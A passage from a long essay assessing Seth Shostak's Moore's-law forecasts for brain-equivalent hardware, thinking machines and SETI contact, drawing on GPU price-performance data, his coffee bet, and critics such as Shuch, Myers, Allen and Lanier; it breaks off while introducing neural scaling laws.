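Shostak's other forecast at Caltech was that a desktop computer would go from matching one human brain to matching the whole species in a further twenty years. This one is easier to check because the answer doesn't depend on the estimate of a brain's computing power. About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009, and log<sub>2</sub> of 6.8 billion is 32.7, so the desktop would need 32.7 more doublings. Those would take 49 years at 18 months each, or 65 years at two years each.

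If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles 13.3 times in twenty years, enough to go from the equivalent of one human brain to about 10,000, the population of a small town. To match the whole species in twenty years, it would have to double about every seven months.

The gap is wider if we use Shostak's own example of progress, the clock speeds of his two computers. Those speeds doubled about every three years, and at that rate machines would take about a century to go from matching one human brain to matching all of them.

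Shostak may also have taken the twenty years from Kurzweil. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument in Kurzweil's 2005 book, he puts all living human intelligence at about 10<sup>26</sup> computations per second and expects $1,000 to buy that much by the mid-2040s. That is about 25 years after his date for a single brain, close to Shostak's twenty. But Kurzweil gets there by assuming, unlike ordinary Moore's law, that the doubling time keeps shrinking by a great deal. In the reconstruction, $1,000 buys 10<sup>17</sup> computations per second in the early 2030s and a billion times more about a dozen years later, so the doubling time over that period would have to be about five months.

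The 2010 paper makes an even bolder prediction, that a machine equal to one human will be followed five years later by a successor that surpasses all of humanity. At 18 months per doubling, computing power grows tenfold in five years. If combined intelligence simply meant combined computing power, and the gain came from hardware alone, computing power would need to double every eight weeks.

Shostak can't have got that from a price chart. The magazine report of his paper, *ET machines sought by astronomer*, presents the claim alongside the idea that an AI would direct its own evolution, and the five years make sense only if machines that design their successors improve much faster than human engineers ever improved chips. They might, but that is a separate assumption, and Moore's law supports the forecast only as far as a machine equal to one brain.

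### What happened to the curve

Clock speed was the first of the three quantities that people call Moore's law to stop rising quickly. For decades engineers could shrink a transistor, lower its voltage and run it faster without making the chip hotter. By the mid-2000s they could no longer lower the voltage much, because small transistors leak current, so a faster clock meant more heat. Desktop processors have run at a few gigahertz ever since. The trend Shostak used to impress his audience had therefore stopped a few years before he spoke. If his megahertz example had continued at its old pace from 2009, an ordinary laptop in 2026 would run at 40 or 50 gigahertz.

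Transistor counts kept doubling for longer. Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019), in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, argue much as Shostak does that older civilizations have probably shifted to machine intelligence, but they concede that the two-year doubling "has probably reached its almost inevitable limit". Transistors only nanometres across are too small to insulate from one another. The three hope that quantum computers will take over, which seems optimistic because quantum computers offer large speed-ups only for certain kinds of problem.

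Warnings like these have often been wrong, and Moravec made fun of them in 1998. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about three micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote articles explaining why progress would soon end. Similar articles appeared in 1996, when details were approaching a tenth of a micrometre. Both times the industry already had solutions in its laboratories. Moravec argued that people who work on a technology see its obstacles very clearly but underestimate what a lot of money can do about them. The warnings of the 2010s were different, because progress on ordinary processors really had slowed.

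Shostak's argument depends on the third quantity, price-performance, which has improved more than talk of the death of Moore's law would suggest. Most of the progress has moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built them to draw video games, and AI developers adopted them because neural networks consist largely of such calculations. Epoch AI collected data on 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the number of operations per second a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years. For the GPUs that AI researchers used most, it doubled every 2.07 years.

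A newer study, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), covers 102 data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025, all made by Nvidia, which dominates the market. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a short format that suits AI, doubled every 1.43 years, which is faster than Moore's law. But launch prices also doubled about every five years. Speed per dollar grew by 41 per cent a year on 16-bit numbers, doubling about every 2.0 years, and by 31 per cent a year on 32-bit numbers, doubling about every 2.5 years.

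When Moore's law was at its strongest, a buyer who waited two years got a faster processor that cost the same and used the same amount of power. Faster GPUs have generally cost more and used more power. Nvidia's top card of 2007 drew 171 watts and its 2025 successor draws 1,100, compared with Shostak's figure of 25 watts for a human brain.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also trace a good deal of the speed to specialisation. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once in 2017, and together these raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. This is the kind of "cleverness" Moore credited in 1975, and like his, it can run out. A designer can halve the length of the numbers from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4, roughly doubling the speed each time, but there isn't much left to halve after that. Some in the industry claim much faster rates, notably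 Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who has claimed a 25-fold gain every five years. Versions of this claim that count the switch to shorter numbers as progress give nearly twice the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measure.

The latest figures are somewhat better. Epoch AI now weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, and finds that performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). But performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the three-year trend may depend heavily on its end date.

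Shostak's doubling time of 18 months was therefore a little short for the period since his talk. Measured doubling times of 1.7 to 2.5 years lengthen the waits in the table by roughly a tenth to two thirds.

### What $1,000 bought in 2020 and buys now

The year Shostak named can be checked against hardware prices. According to Carlsmith, an Nvidia V100, a standard AI chip in 2020, cost about $10,000 and performed 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so $1,000 bought 10<sup>13</sup>. Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 is about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second per dollar, a unit that multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits. For 16-bit arithmetic, that is nearly 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second for $1,000.

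| Brain estimate | Share of a brain for $1,000 in 2020 | Share of a brain for $1,000 at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | One whole brain | About nine brains |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | A tenth | About nine tenths |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | A hundredth | About a eleventh |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | A thousandth | Just under a hundredth |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | A ten-thousandth | Just under a thousandth |

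In 2020, $1,000 worth of AI chip matched only the lowest estimate for a brain. It reached a tenth of Moravec's figure and a thousandth of Kurzweil's. If the recent trend has held, it passed Moravec's figure during 2026. At doubling times of 1.7 to 2.5 years, it will reach 10<sup>15</sup> between about 2032 and 2035, and Kurzweil's 10<sup>16</sup> between about 2038 and 2043.

Moravec's level arrived by 2026, before the 2029 that the formula gave at 18 months per doubling, even though measured progress was slower than the formula assumed. This is because the calculation started with a laptop's main processor and ended with an AI chip. GPUs already offered far more arithmetic per dollar in 2009. Running Epoch AI's older trend backwards from the V100 suggests about 4.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second for $1,000, some 45 times the MacBook's figure. Starting from a graphics card and assuming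 slower growth would have given about 2028, close to the formula's 2029, because the formula's two errors, a start that was too low and growth that was too fast, roughly cancel.

These figures make the machines look better than they are in a few ways. Nobody can buy a tenth of a V100, and Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of one of its successors, the H100, at $26,000 for the card alone. So this isn't Shostak's desktop, or at least not one that many people have. The speeds are peaks from the makers' specifications, which real programs seldom reach. And a 16-bit operation handles numbers of three or four digits, while Moravec had in mind instructions that add ten-digit numbers. The lower precision may not matter much, since there's little reason to think that neurons work to ten digits either.

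Memory is a more serious problem. In 1998 Moravec concluded that a machine needs 100 terabytes of memory as well as 100 million MIPS, supposing that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte. People who quote him usually forget the memory requirement. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and costs $26,000, so $1,000 buys about 3 gigabytes. That is too little by a factor of more than 30,000, or fifteen doublings.

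Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the memory a dollar buys on these chips grows by only 9 per cent a year, so each of those doublings takes eight years. Fifteen of them take 120 years, and at that rate $1,000 won't buy Moravec's full specification until the 2140s. This is surely too pessimistic, because ordinary computer memory costs far less than the kind attached to AI chips, and one byte per synapse is a guess. But it shows roughly how far the date can move when a forecaster chooses a different hardware measure. Even the 2140s would fall within 250 years of the first radio transmitters.

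## Which dates has Shostak given, and how have they fared?

Shostak has put dates on the arrival of thinking machines since at least 2009. In earlier interviews he gave no year. He told Siduri in 2001 that machines would end up running the planet, and in a Pittsburgh newspaper report, *Alien hunt in space may score by 2025*, Woods (2003) quotes him on machines 100,000 times smarter than humans that take control.

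Shostak's later forecasts predict three things: the year when affordable hardware matches the processing power of a brain, the year when a machine thinks, and the longest possible interval between radio and thinking machines. He often gives two of these together, but he could easily be wrong about the hardware and right about the interval.

Shostak made two of these forecasts in 2016. In January, in *Could this be humanity's last century?* (2016), he told readers to expect "generalized artificial intelligence" before 2100. He meant machines that can do the thinking for any white-collar job, including the top ones, which is a much stricter standard than an IQ test. He made the second forecast in September, in the San Francisco talk with the horse and the Maserati. Wall (2016) reported on the talk for Space.com in *Electronic E.T.*

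| Statement | Hardware matches a brain | Machines think | Longest interval from radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Shostak at Caltech | 2020, for a $1,000 desktop | 2020, 2050 or 2100 | – |
| Undated, Abbasi's interview | 2020, for most home computers | 10 to 200 years after the hardware | A few centuries |
| 2010, *ET machines sought by astronomer* and Marketplace | 2040, for consumer computers | Probably this century | At most a few hundred years |
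| Undated, Smithsonian magazine | – | Within 20 to 50 years, citing AI researchers | – |
| January 2016, *Could this be humanity's last century?* | Already small enough for an iPad | Before 2100 | – |
| September 2016, Wall | Already passed, in fairly cheap devices | 2100, 2150 or 2250, against Kurzweil's 2045 | A few centuries |
| 2017, Shostak's editorial | – | – | A century or two, from radio and lasers |
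| Undated, Caltech Alumni Association | – | – | Two centuries |
| 2021, Guardian article quoted by Futurism | – | Mid-century, citing AI researchers | – |
| March 2026, Cosmic Log | – | Most capable intelligence on Earth within 100 years | – |

Of the years in the table, only 2020 has passed. Judged by what $1,000 buys in AI chips, the hardware forecast for that year missed by about six years on Moravec's figure for a brain and will miss by roughly twenty on Kurzweil's. The later hardware date of 2040 has held up much better. As for thinking, no machine in 2020 could do every white-collar job, and whether the systems of 2026 think depends on the standard.

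For hardware, Shostak gave a date of 2020, pushed it back twenty years the following year, and by 2016 was treating the matter as settled. His argument about the iPad was that a synapse is a few thousand nanometres across, while a transistor is hundreds of times smaller. But the comparison also depends on how many there are. The main chip in Apple's 2014 iPad had about three billion transistors, while Moravec's figure for the brain is 100 trillion synapses, more than 30,000 times as many. Wall's claim that people already make fairly cheap devices with more computing power than a brain was true, at best, on the lowest of Carlsmith's estimates.

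Shostak takes two of his dates for thinking machines, mid-century and "20 to 50 years", from AI researchers. "This century" seems to be his own best guess. He gave 2250 as an outer limit, to show how little the date matters to him. The forecast he made in March 2026, that a machine will outdo everyone by 2126, is the only one in the table that he says he is sure of. It rules out 2150 and 2250, which he still allowed ten years earlier.

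Between 2010 and 2017, the bound in the last column stays somewhere between one century and a few. Counting from 1900, a thinking machine in 2020 would have given an interval of 120 years. The year 2045 gives 145, 2050 gives 150, 2100 gives 200, 2126 gives 226, 2150 gives 250 and 2250 gives 350. A later start shortens all of these intervals. Counting from the televised Olympics of 1936, which Hollingham, in *What If the Aliens We Are Looking For Are AI?*, takes as the first major broadcast to reach other stars, shortens them by 36 years. Counting from the first *I Love Lucy*, Shostak's example at Caltech, shortens them by 51.

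### A date that doesn't matter

Shostak has a point when he says that the date doesn't matter. His claim is about centuries, so it would be unfair to judge it as a prediction about 2020, the year he read off Moravec's graph. If the first thinking machine arrives in 2060, it will still have come only 160 years after radio.

But a claim this loose is also very hard to weaken with evidence, and nobody now alive will live to see the date pass that could prove it wrong. Suppose someone in 2009 was 90 per cent confident that thinking machines would arrive by 2250, and thought every year until then equally likely. Seventeen years without such a machine should lower that confidence to 89 per cent, and a further century only to 82 per cent.

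They may well see it confirmed, at least for Earth, because a single thinking machine would be enough. This lopsidedness isn't a fault in itself, since many true claims about slow processes share it. But readers have to judge the claim by Shostak's reasons, because he has barely any record outside hardware.

In his January 2016 essay, Shostak loosens the claim further. He grants that readers may quibble over whether all his predictions will come true this century, then asks whether they really think it won't happen in the next thousand years. That is a reasonable question about the human future, but a thousand years is too long for his argument about aliens. A machine built in 3016 would arrive 1,116 years after radio, which is well beyond "a few hundred". His own latest date, 2250, is a sensible cutoff.

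Shostak once used Moore's law to forecast when astronomers would find aliens, and his listeners could expect to check that forecast for themselves.

### The date of first contact

In October 2003 Shostak told the International Astronautical Congress in Bremen that radio telescopes would pick up an alien transmitter between 2014 and 2027. Shostak (2003) calls this "a rather definite prediction" in *Alien life is not so far away*, a newspaper extract from the speech. The journal *Acta Astronautica* published the full calculation in 2004, and he presented an updated version at Caltech in 2009, a few minutes before he gave his forecast about thinking machines.

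The method has two parts. The first is the number of systems a search must examine, on average, before it comes across a transmitter:

$$\text{systems to examine} = \frac{\text{candidate star systems in the galaxy}}{N}$$

*N* is the number of transmitting societies, as in the Drake equation. If societies are common, the nearest one is close and the search is short. Shostak took his range for *N* from his colleagues' guesses, which ran from Drake's 10,000 to Sagan's million or more. Those guesses put the nearest society between 200 and 1,000 light-years away.

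The second part is the speed of the search. SETI receivers run on digital electronics, so Shostak assumed that their speed doubles every 18 months. At Caltech he combined the two parts and calculated that astronomers should succeed by 2015 if Sagan was right about a couple of million societies. The date became 2023 with the science writer Isaac Asimov's guess of 670,000, and 2027 with Drake's 10,000. By 2027, observers would have examined the nearest million star systems.

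Most of these dates are consistent with each other. Drake's number requires a search 200 times as large as Sagan's, which takes 7.6 doublings, or eleven and a half years, and Shostak's dates for the two are twelve years apart. Asimov's date looks wrong, though. His number is a third of Sagan's, so it should add about two and a half years and give 2017 or 2018. Shostak doesn't explain the extra years, and they may be a mistake.

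The figures also assume that societies live near only some stars. If examining a million systems is enough to find one of 10,000 societies, the galaxy must have about ten billion candidate systems, or one for every twenty stars. Shostak refers to "interesting" star systems, chiefly those that might have planets like Earth. If transmitters could be near any star, finding one of Drake's 10,000 societies would require searching 20 million systems, which would take another six or seven years.

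Because of exponential growth, even a large error in *N* changes the predicted date only slightly, as with the estimates of a brain. Nobody knows *N* to within a factor of a hundred, but an error that large shifts the date by only ten years. If the galaxy had only ten transmitting societies, the same calculation would put first contact in about 2042. That is a delay of only fifteen years for a nearly empty galaxy, which is a reason to be wary of the method.

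In the journal version, Shostak expected progress in chips to slow, an assumption he had dropped by 2009. According to SpaceDaily's *First Contact Within 20 Years* (2004), the paper assumed computing power would double every 18 months until 2015 and every 36 months after that, because transistors would by then be hard to shrink. That gives eight doublings from 2003 to 2015 and four more by 2027, a total speed-up of about 4,000 times.

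### The cup of coffee

Shostak backed the forecast with a bet at the Bremen lecture. According to Scientific American's *Intelligent Aliens May Know about Us Well before We Find Out* (2018), he wagered everyone in the audience a cup of Starbucks that astronomers would find E.T. within two dozen years, which made the deadline 2027.

At Caltech he again gave two dozen years, which by then meant 2033. In *ET is (probably) out there*, a talk in California, Shostak (2012) gave 24 years, or 2036. Hot Air's *I think we'll find E.T. within two dozen years* (2014) repeats the forecast for a fourth time, with the date now 2038. Shostak's own essay in Nautilus, *If ET Exists, We'll Find Him in the Next 20 Years* (2016), set the deadline for his coffee bet at 2035. Micu (2017), in *Senior SETI astronomer will bet you that intelligent aliens are due*, reported a bet on the next 20 years, or 2037. That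 same month Shostak was telling science journalists about the Bremen bet, which still had ten years to run.

Shostak's dates were supposed to come from a calculation, and a calculation that gives 2027 in 2009 shouldn't give 2038 in 2014. Strictly speaking, he never moved a deadline, because he made a separate bet with each new audience. But his date for observing a million star systems also changed, from 2027 in his Caltech talk to 2036 in The Debrief's undated interview, *SETI Astronomer Bets You a Cup of Coffee that We Find Aliens*. He had opened the Caltech talk by joking that when SETI researchers predict a discovery, the date is tightly correlated with the number of years until they expect to retire.

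Shostak told Abbasi he meant that SETI, if it has any merit, should work within a generation rather than in a thousand years. The exact number, he said, had never been the point. He gave a similar reply about thinking machines, but this prediction is much easier to prove wrong, because a generation is short enough to live through. He accepted that risk at Caltech, where he said that a generation without a discovery would mean "something very fundamentally wrong with our assumptions".

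By March 2026 no signal had been found, and Shostak was ready to buy the coffee he had bet, although under the original terms the Bremen audience can't claim it until October 2027. "Maybe it was just wishful thinking," he told Cosmic Log, though he thought the forecast owed more to the known rate of improvement in the experiments. In his Nautilus essay ten years earlier, he had written that his hopes were not wishful thinking and were firmly grounded in the logic of SETI.

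The confidence calculation gives a very different result for this forecast. Someone who in 2003 was 90 per cent sure of contact within 24 years, with every year equally likely, should be only 27 per cent sure after 23 years of silence. Confidence falls this far because the forecast took a real risk of being wrong. But the calculation assumes that the search went ahead at the planned speed, which did not happen.

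### Forty-two dishes

Shostak told his Caltech audience that observers had looked carefully at fewer than 1,000 stars over a wide range of frequencies. Mountain View Voice gives a figure of 750. If that number had doubled every 18 months, it would have reached roughly 25,000 to 35,000 by November 2016. In Nautilus that month, Shostak wrote that a million systems would be hundreds of times more than astronomers had carefully examined, which puts the actual number at about 5,000 at most. The search had therefore covered a fifth or less of the stars it would have covered at that pace.

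The number of radio channels a receiver can monitor also hasn't grown as Moore's law would predict. When Shostak advised on the film *Contact*, which came out in 1997, his group was monitoring 56 million channels. Doubling every 18 months would have raised that to some 360 billion by 2016, but according to the Nautilus essay, a modern receiver has tens or even hundreds of millions. Channel count is only a partial measure of search speed, since a faster computer can also look at more stars at once, and a receiver covering ten gigahertz has room for only about ten billion channels one hertz wide.

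Lack of money explains most of the shortfall. Before 2009 the SETI Institute's astronomers had to borrow other people's telescopes. Woods reports that they got three weeks a year at the Arecibo dish in Puerto Rico, enough for about 60 star systems. The Institute planned to have its own Allen Telescope Array in northern California finished around 2006, with 350 dishes surveying about 1,000 star systems a year at first. In 2009 the array had 42 dishes, and Mountain View Voice reports that the Institute needed another $35 million for the rest. The Institute didn't find the money, and from April to December 2011 it couldn't afford to run even the 42. The array still had 42 dishes in 2016.

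In 2014 Shostak told Space.com that the 24-year forecast depended on continued funding, which was then "in dire straits". He was right, and the condition greatly changes what the forecast means. Moore's law lowers the price of electronics, but somebody still has to buy them, and it doesn't make steel dishes, land or astronomers cheaper. In 2016 the array could examine three stars at once, and Shostak thought that more computing power could raise the number to over 100.

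Dishes also matter because signals weaken with the square of the distance. A signal from 1,000 light-years away is 25 times fainter than the same signal from 200 light-years, so observers who work outwards from Earth need more sensitive telescopes as well as faster computers. Shostak told the journalists in 2017 that the collecting area of the world's radio telescopes grows by about two orders of magnitude per century. It therefore doubles every 15 years, ten times more slowly than the electronics. At that rate, a 25-fold increase in sensitivity would take about 70 years, unless observers also listened to each star for longer or built quieter receivers.

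The 2004 paper avoids this problem by assumption. Shuch's *When Will We Achieve Contact?* (2004) quotes its caveats that Shostak took all *N* alien transmitters to be detectable and did not consider their power or how much of the time they are switched on. This is a large assumption, because according to the Caltech alumni essay, even the best experiments could pick up a transmitter broadcasting in every direction across the galaxy only if its power were about 10,000 times humanity's entire energy use.

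### The other end of the link

Paul Shuch, who ran the SETI League, a separate organisation of SETI enthusiasts in New Jersey, was in the audience at Bremen and thought his "respected colleague should know better". He argued that astronomers could predict how many channels they would monitor and how many stars they would survey, but not the date, decade or even century of contact, because that depends on senders they know nothing about. He also suspected that radio might be a rare choice among advanced societies. He thought Shostak wanted a date because an expensive new telescope needs donors, and donors like to know when to expect results.

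Shostak answered, according to SpaceDaily, that he had used the SETI community's own assumptions. That is a fair defence of his honesty, and it makes the forecast conditional, with success coming by 2027 if SETI's usual guesses are right. But it gives an outsider no reason to accept those guesses. Asked in the Debrief interview why a million star systems should be enough, he said "it's my gut", although in 2003 he had said that he wanted to improve on "gut feeling" speculation.

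Shuch was kinder in *When Will We Reach India?* (2006), published two years after his first editorial. He calls the method sound and compares Shostak to Columbus, who could have promised Queen Isabella that he would reach India in sixty days if his assumptions were correct. Shuch also admits to a bad forecast of his own. In the 1990s he predicted that Project ARGUS, his organisation's network of listening stations, would have 5,000 stations by 2000, but it got just over a hundred. The forecast failed on the human side of the search, which he had considered safe to predict. The Allen array also fell short on the human side.

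Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur sympathetic to SETI, left Shostak's standard talk in 2006 pessimistic. In *Sorry, SETI, ET not phoning*, published on Brad Ideas, he reasons that a signal must be deliberate or accidental. An advanced society that wanted us to notice it would know what beginners can detect and would make its signal obvious, so a quick first look should have found it. Accidental signals fade as engineers learn to stop wasting power, and the most modern radio transmissions would have sounded like noise to an engineer fifty years earlier. He concludes that a long, painstaking search is unlikely to succeed in either case.

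The part about accidental signals is hard to answer, and Shostak largely agrees with it, though both men make an exception for big radars. The part about deliberate signals is weaker. At Caltech, Shostak imagined a society that flashes a laser at each planet in turn on a long list of those with oxygen in their air. Such a signal could be very bright for an instant and then absent for months, so observers would have to be looking at the right moment. In that case, it would be worth continuing to search, and we could conclude very little from the searches so far.

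The biologist PZ Myers was harsher in *The SETI boondoggle*, written for Freethought Blogs in September 2013. He objects that Shostak counts the stars but ignores the distances between them. He argues that stray broadcasts are too faint to detect, so aliens would have to aim a signal at our star, an unexceptional one among 10<sup>22</sup>, and use a significant fraction of their own star's energy to do it. Since humans do nothing of the kind, he sees no reason to expect it of aliens. Myers also denies that the early appearance of life on Earth is evidence of radios elsewhere, because life existed here for four billion years before anything built one.

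Myers's figure for the energy is far too high. Even the transmitter in the alumni essay, which broadcasts to the whole galaxy at 10,000 times humanity's energy use, would need less than a billionth of the Sun's output. An aimed signal needs much less energy. Shostak calculates that the biggest lasers on Earth, seen from 100 light-years away, would outshine the Sun hundreds of times or more for a billionth of a second. The rest of Myers's case is better. Life has to evolve a very long way to get from bacteria to radio engineers, and Shostak's estimates of *N* include a guess about that step which nobody can check. Myers also points out that 20 or 30 years is conveniently short on the timescales SETI researchers like to invoke.

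Two other people Woods interviewed in 2003 made milder versions of the complaint. Marc Rayman of NASA couldn't see how anyone could expect such an important result so soon when scientists understood so little. Stuart Kingsley, who looked for alien lasers from an observatory in Ohio, recalled many optimistic predictions of success within a few years and asked where the results were.

Shostak will probably not live to see anything that would persuade him nobody is out there. In *Nautilus* he wrote that SETI isn't a traditional science problem in which a hypothesis can be falsified, because a search can prove that aliens exist but never that they don't. In *When Does SETI Throw in the Towel?*, a column for Space.com, he said that if astronomers had found nothing by the second half of this century, he would reconsider the search strategy before doubting that aliens exist. That is defensible,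 given how little of the sky anyone has examined, but it softens his remark at Caltech about something being fundamentally wrong, because he would first give up his assumption about where to look.

### Two forecasts from one law

The forecasts of alien contact and of thinking machines use the same method. Each projects improvements in electronics forward to the year they reach a guessed level. That level is very uncertain, and the year looks precise only because the growth is exponential. The failure of the contact forecast is therefore a reason to worry about forecasts of thinking machines that rely on hardware.

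Chips improved after 2003 at close to the pace Shostak expected. In November 2025 Breakthrough Listen, a SETI project that the billionaire Yuri Milner has backed with $100 million, reported an AI system built with Nvidia that searches for fast radio bursts over 600 times faster than its existing software. The forecast still failed because the number of stars examined also depended on telescopes and donations, and a discovery requires a working transmitter with a strong enough signal, none of which follows Moore's law. A forecaster who extrapolates from the one factor that grows exponentially, and assumes the others will be ready in time, will tend to predict too early a date.

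A missed date for contact doesn't refute the claim about machines, however, because programmers on Earth don't need a signal from space to succeed. They also have far more money than SETI, which has no customers, while chip makers and AI companies have many.

The two forecasts also conflict. The contact forecast assumes that observers will work through star systems that might have planets like Earth. A few minutes after presenting it, Shostak told the same audience that this may be "the wrong strategy". If he is right about the machines, astronomers were searching the wrong star systems, and he should not have expected the contact forecast to come true.

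Software is the part of Shostak's machine forecast that doesn't follow Moore's law, but he at least allowed a wide margin for it. His forecast of contact with aliens allowed no margin for error about the radio dishes or the aliens themselves.

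## Does more computing power lead to thinking machines?

In 2009 Shostak told an audience at Caltech that machines might think if the programmers could keep up. A computer about as fast as a human brain already existed. In May 2008 Roadrunner, an IBM supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, passed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. It cost far more than $1,000, but price doesn't affect the radio-to-AI interval. Nobody knew what program would have made Roadrunner think, and the laboratory used it mostly to simulate how nuclear weapons age.

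### Speed without a program

Critics of Moravec and Kurzweil had been pointing out for years that a chart of price-performance shows how many operations $1,000 buys, but not which operations the machine should perform. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) observe in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that a forecaster who uses Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive is still asking readers to trust his judgement that a certain amount of computing will produce it.

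Animal brains also suggest that size isn't enough. Gale and colleagues, the three scientists who applied Moore's law to SETI in 2019, note that elephants have brains more than twice as large as ours, while a bee with about a million neurons can fly, navigate, forage, build and communicate with its hive. They conclude that programming seems "no less important than brain capacity". But if a bee does all that with a hundred-thousandth of our neurons, a clever enough program might think on much less hardware than a brain, and thinking machines could arrive before the hardware date rather than after it.

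Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, criticised Kurzweil and Moravec by name in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay published by Edge in 2000. He thought software followed a reverse Moore's law, becoming slower and more bloated as processors got faster. Around 1990, his laptop took an hour to index his files. Ten years later, his laptop was faster in every respect, but the same job ran overnight.

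If the work a program does grows with the square of the amount of data, a computer 100 times as fast can handle only ten times as much data in the same time. A small mistake in one part of a large program can also stop the whole program. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

The best-known version of the objection came from Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder whose money started the Allen Telescope Array. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) argued against Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, the point at which machines outrun human abilities. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument in steps. Programmers could get the software for such machines by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch,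 but Allen and Greaves expected all three to take too long.

They doubted that copying a brain would avoid the need to understand it. In a passage that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes, they compare it to simulating a bird in flight, which requires the programmer to know how the bird's parts work together as well as having a complete diagram of its anatomy. They also expected understanding to come more slowly as it got deeper, because each new level of detail demands more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, an effect they called the complexity brake.

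### Sixty years of forecasts

AI researchers had also been wrong many times about how soon advances would come. In 1955 four of them, including John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these that summer.

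Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal was reasonable for its time, and that its organisers were as expert as anyone could be. But the IBM 701, a leading computer of the day, had only 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected such machines to think was assuming, probably without noticing, that thinking doesn't require most of what a brain does. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, saw the trouble much better in 1965, when he described a pattern of early successes that led to lofty claims and then to unexpected difficulties.

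Armstrong and colleagues also studied 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were scattered over many decades, and the experts did no better than anyone else. More than a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Shostak had noticed this too, and told Siduri in 2001 that success was always just around the corner.

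### Decades and centuries

Most of these critics were arguing about what would happen within decades. Allen and Greaves grant that a singularity might happen one day and say only that it will be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts objects that without some measure of how far there is to go and how fast progress is, nobody can tell whether slow progress rules out a particular date. If so, the argument can't rule out a singularity by 2045, let alone by 2250. Lanier was attacking forecasts for about 2020, and the intellectual achievements he thought were missing might well come in the two centuries after that.

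The record of missed forecasts doesn't settle the question either. Researchers who always predict success in twenty years could be thirty years early or a thousand years early, and their forecasts would look the same in both cases.

But two of the arguments do count against Shostak's weaker claim. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that need "grind", meaning steady work and resources, from problems that need insight. Their main example of grind is Moore's law, because the efforts of many thousands of engineers average out to a fairly smooth curve. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which was still unsolved when they wrote. Nobody could have predicted the year of its proof. If building a thinking machine is like solving several such problems, its date is just as hard to predict, and nothing guarantees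 that it will come within centuries. Mathematicians, for example, took more than two thousand years to show that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass.

Lanier's other argument would also apply over centuries. He suspected that the trouble with software might lie in the nature of complex systems rather than in human error. In every system he knew of, the parts that could change quickly couldn't change very much. Germs can become resistant to a drug within years, but they would need an enormously long time to evolve into owls. If that holds for all software, faster chips alone won't produce a thinking machine, even in two hundred years.

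Shostak had no answer to either argument in 2001 or 2009, and Gale and colleagues had none in their letter. They grant that programming matters as much as capacity, but still call it "inevitable" that computers will overtake human brains within the foreseeable future. Smithsonian magazine's *Reaching the Singularity May be Humanity's Greatest and Last Accomplishment*, a summary of the letter, adds the doubt that brains may process information in some special way that machines can't match. Apart from their hopes for quantum computers, Gale and colleagues were confident mostly because a program had taught itself to play chess.

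### Programs that learn

Deep Blue won at chess by searching enormous numbers of moves, aided by strategies that people had programmed into it. AlphaZero, which Google's researchers described in 2018, started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It played itself millions of times and kept what worked. Gale and colleagues stress that it beat human masters at all three games with strategies its programmers hadn't known.

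In 2019, AlphaZero was a long way from general intelligence. A board game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games a day without hurting anyone. Most white-collar jobs have none of these advantages. But AlphaZero showed that programmers don't always need to know how to solve a problem to build a machine that solves it.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the study of machines that learn by trial and error, argued in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that AI research usually follows the same course. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first tried to build their own knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while. Then general methods of search and learning, which could use much more computing, overtook the hand-designed ones. Sutton attributed this to the falling cost of computation.

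Sutton's essay describes the history of a few fields and doesn't prove a general law. But it provides the link between hardware and software that is missing from Shostak's talk. If learning methods improve whenever they have more computing power, then cheaper computing leads to better software as well as faster machines.

The learning methods that matter most here use neural networks. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, billions of them in a modern language model. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the values to reduce those errors. People write the training procedure, which is fairly short, but the network's abilities develop during training, and people often can't explain them.

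In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how much more computing helps. They trained language models of many sizes to predict the next piece of a text, and found that the average error, or loss, followed a simple rule:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

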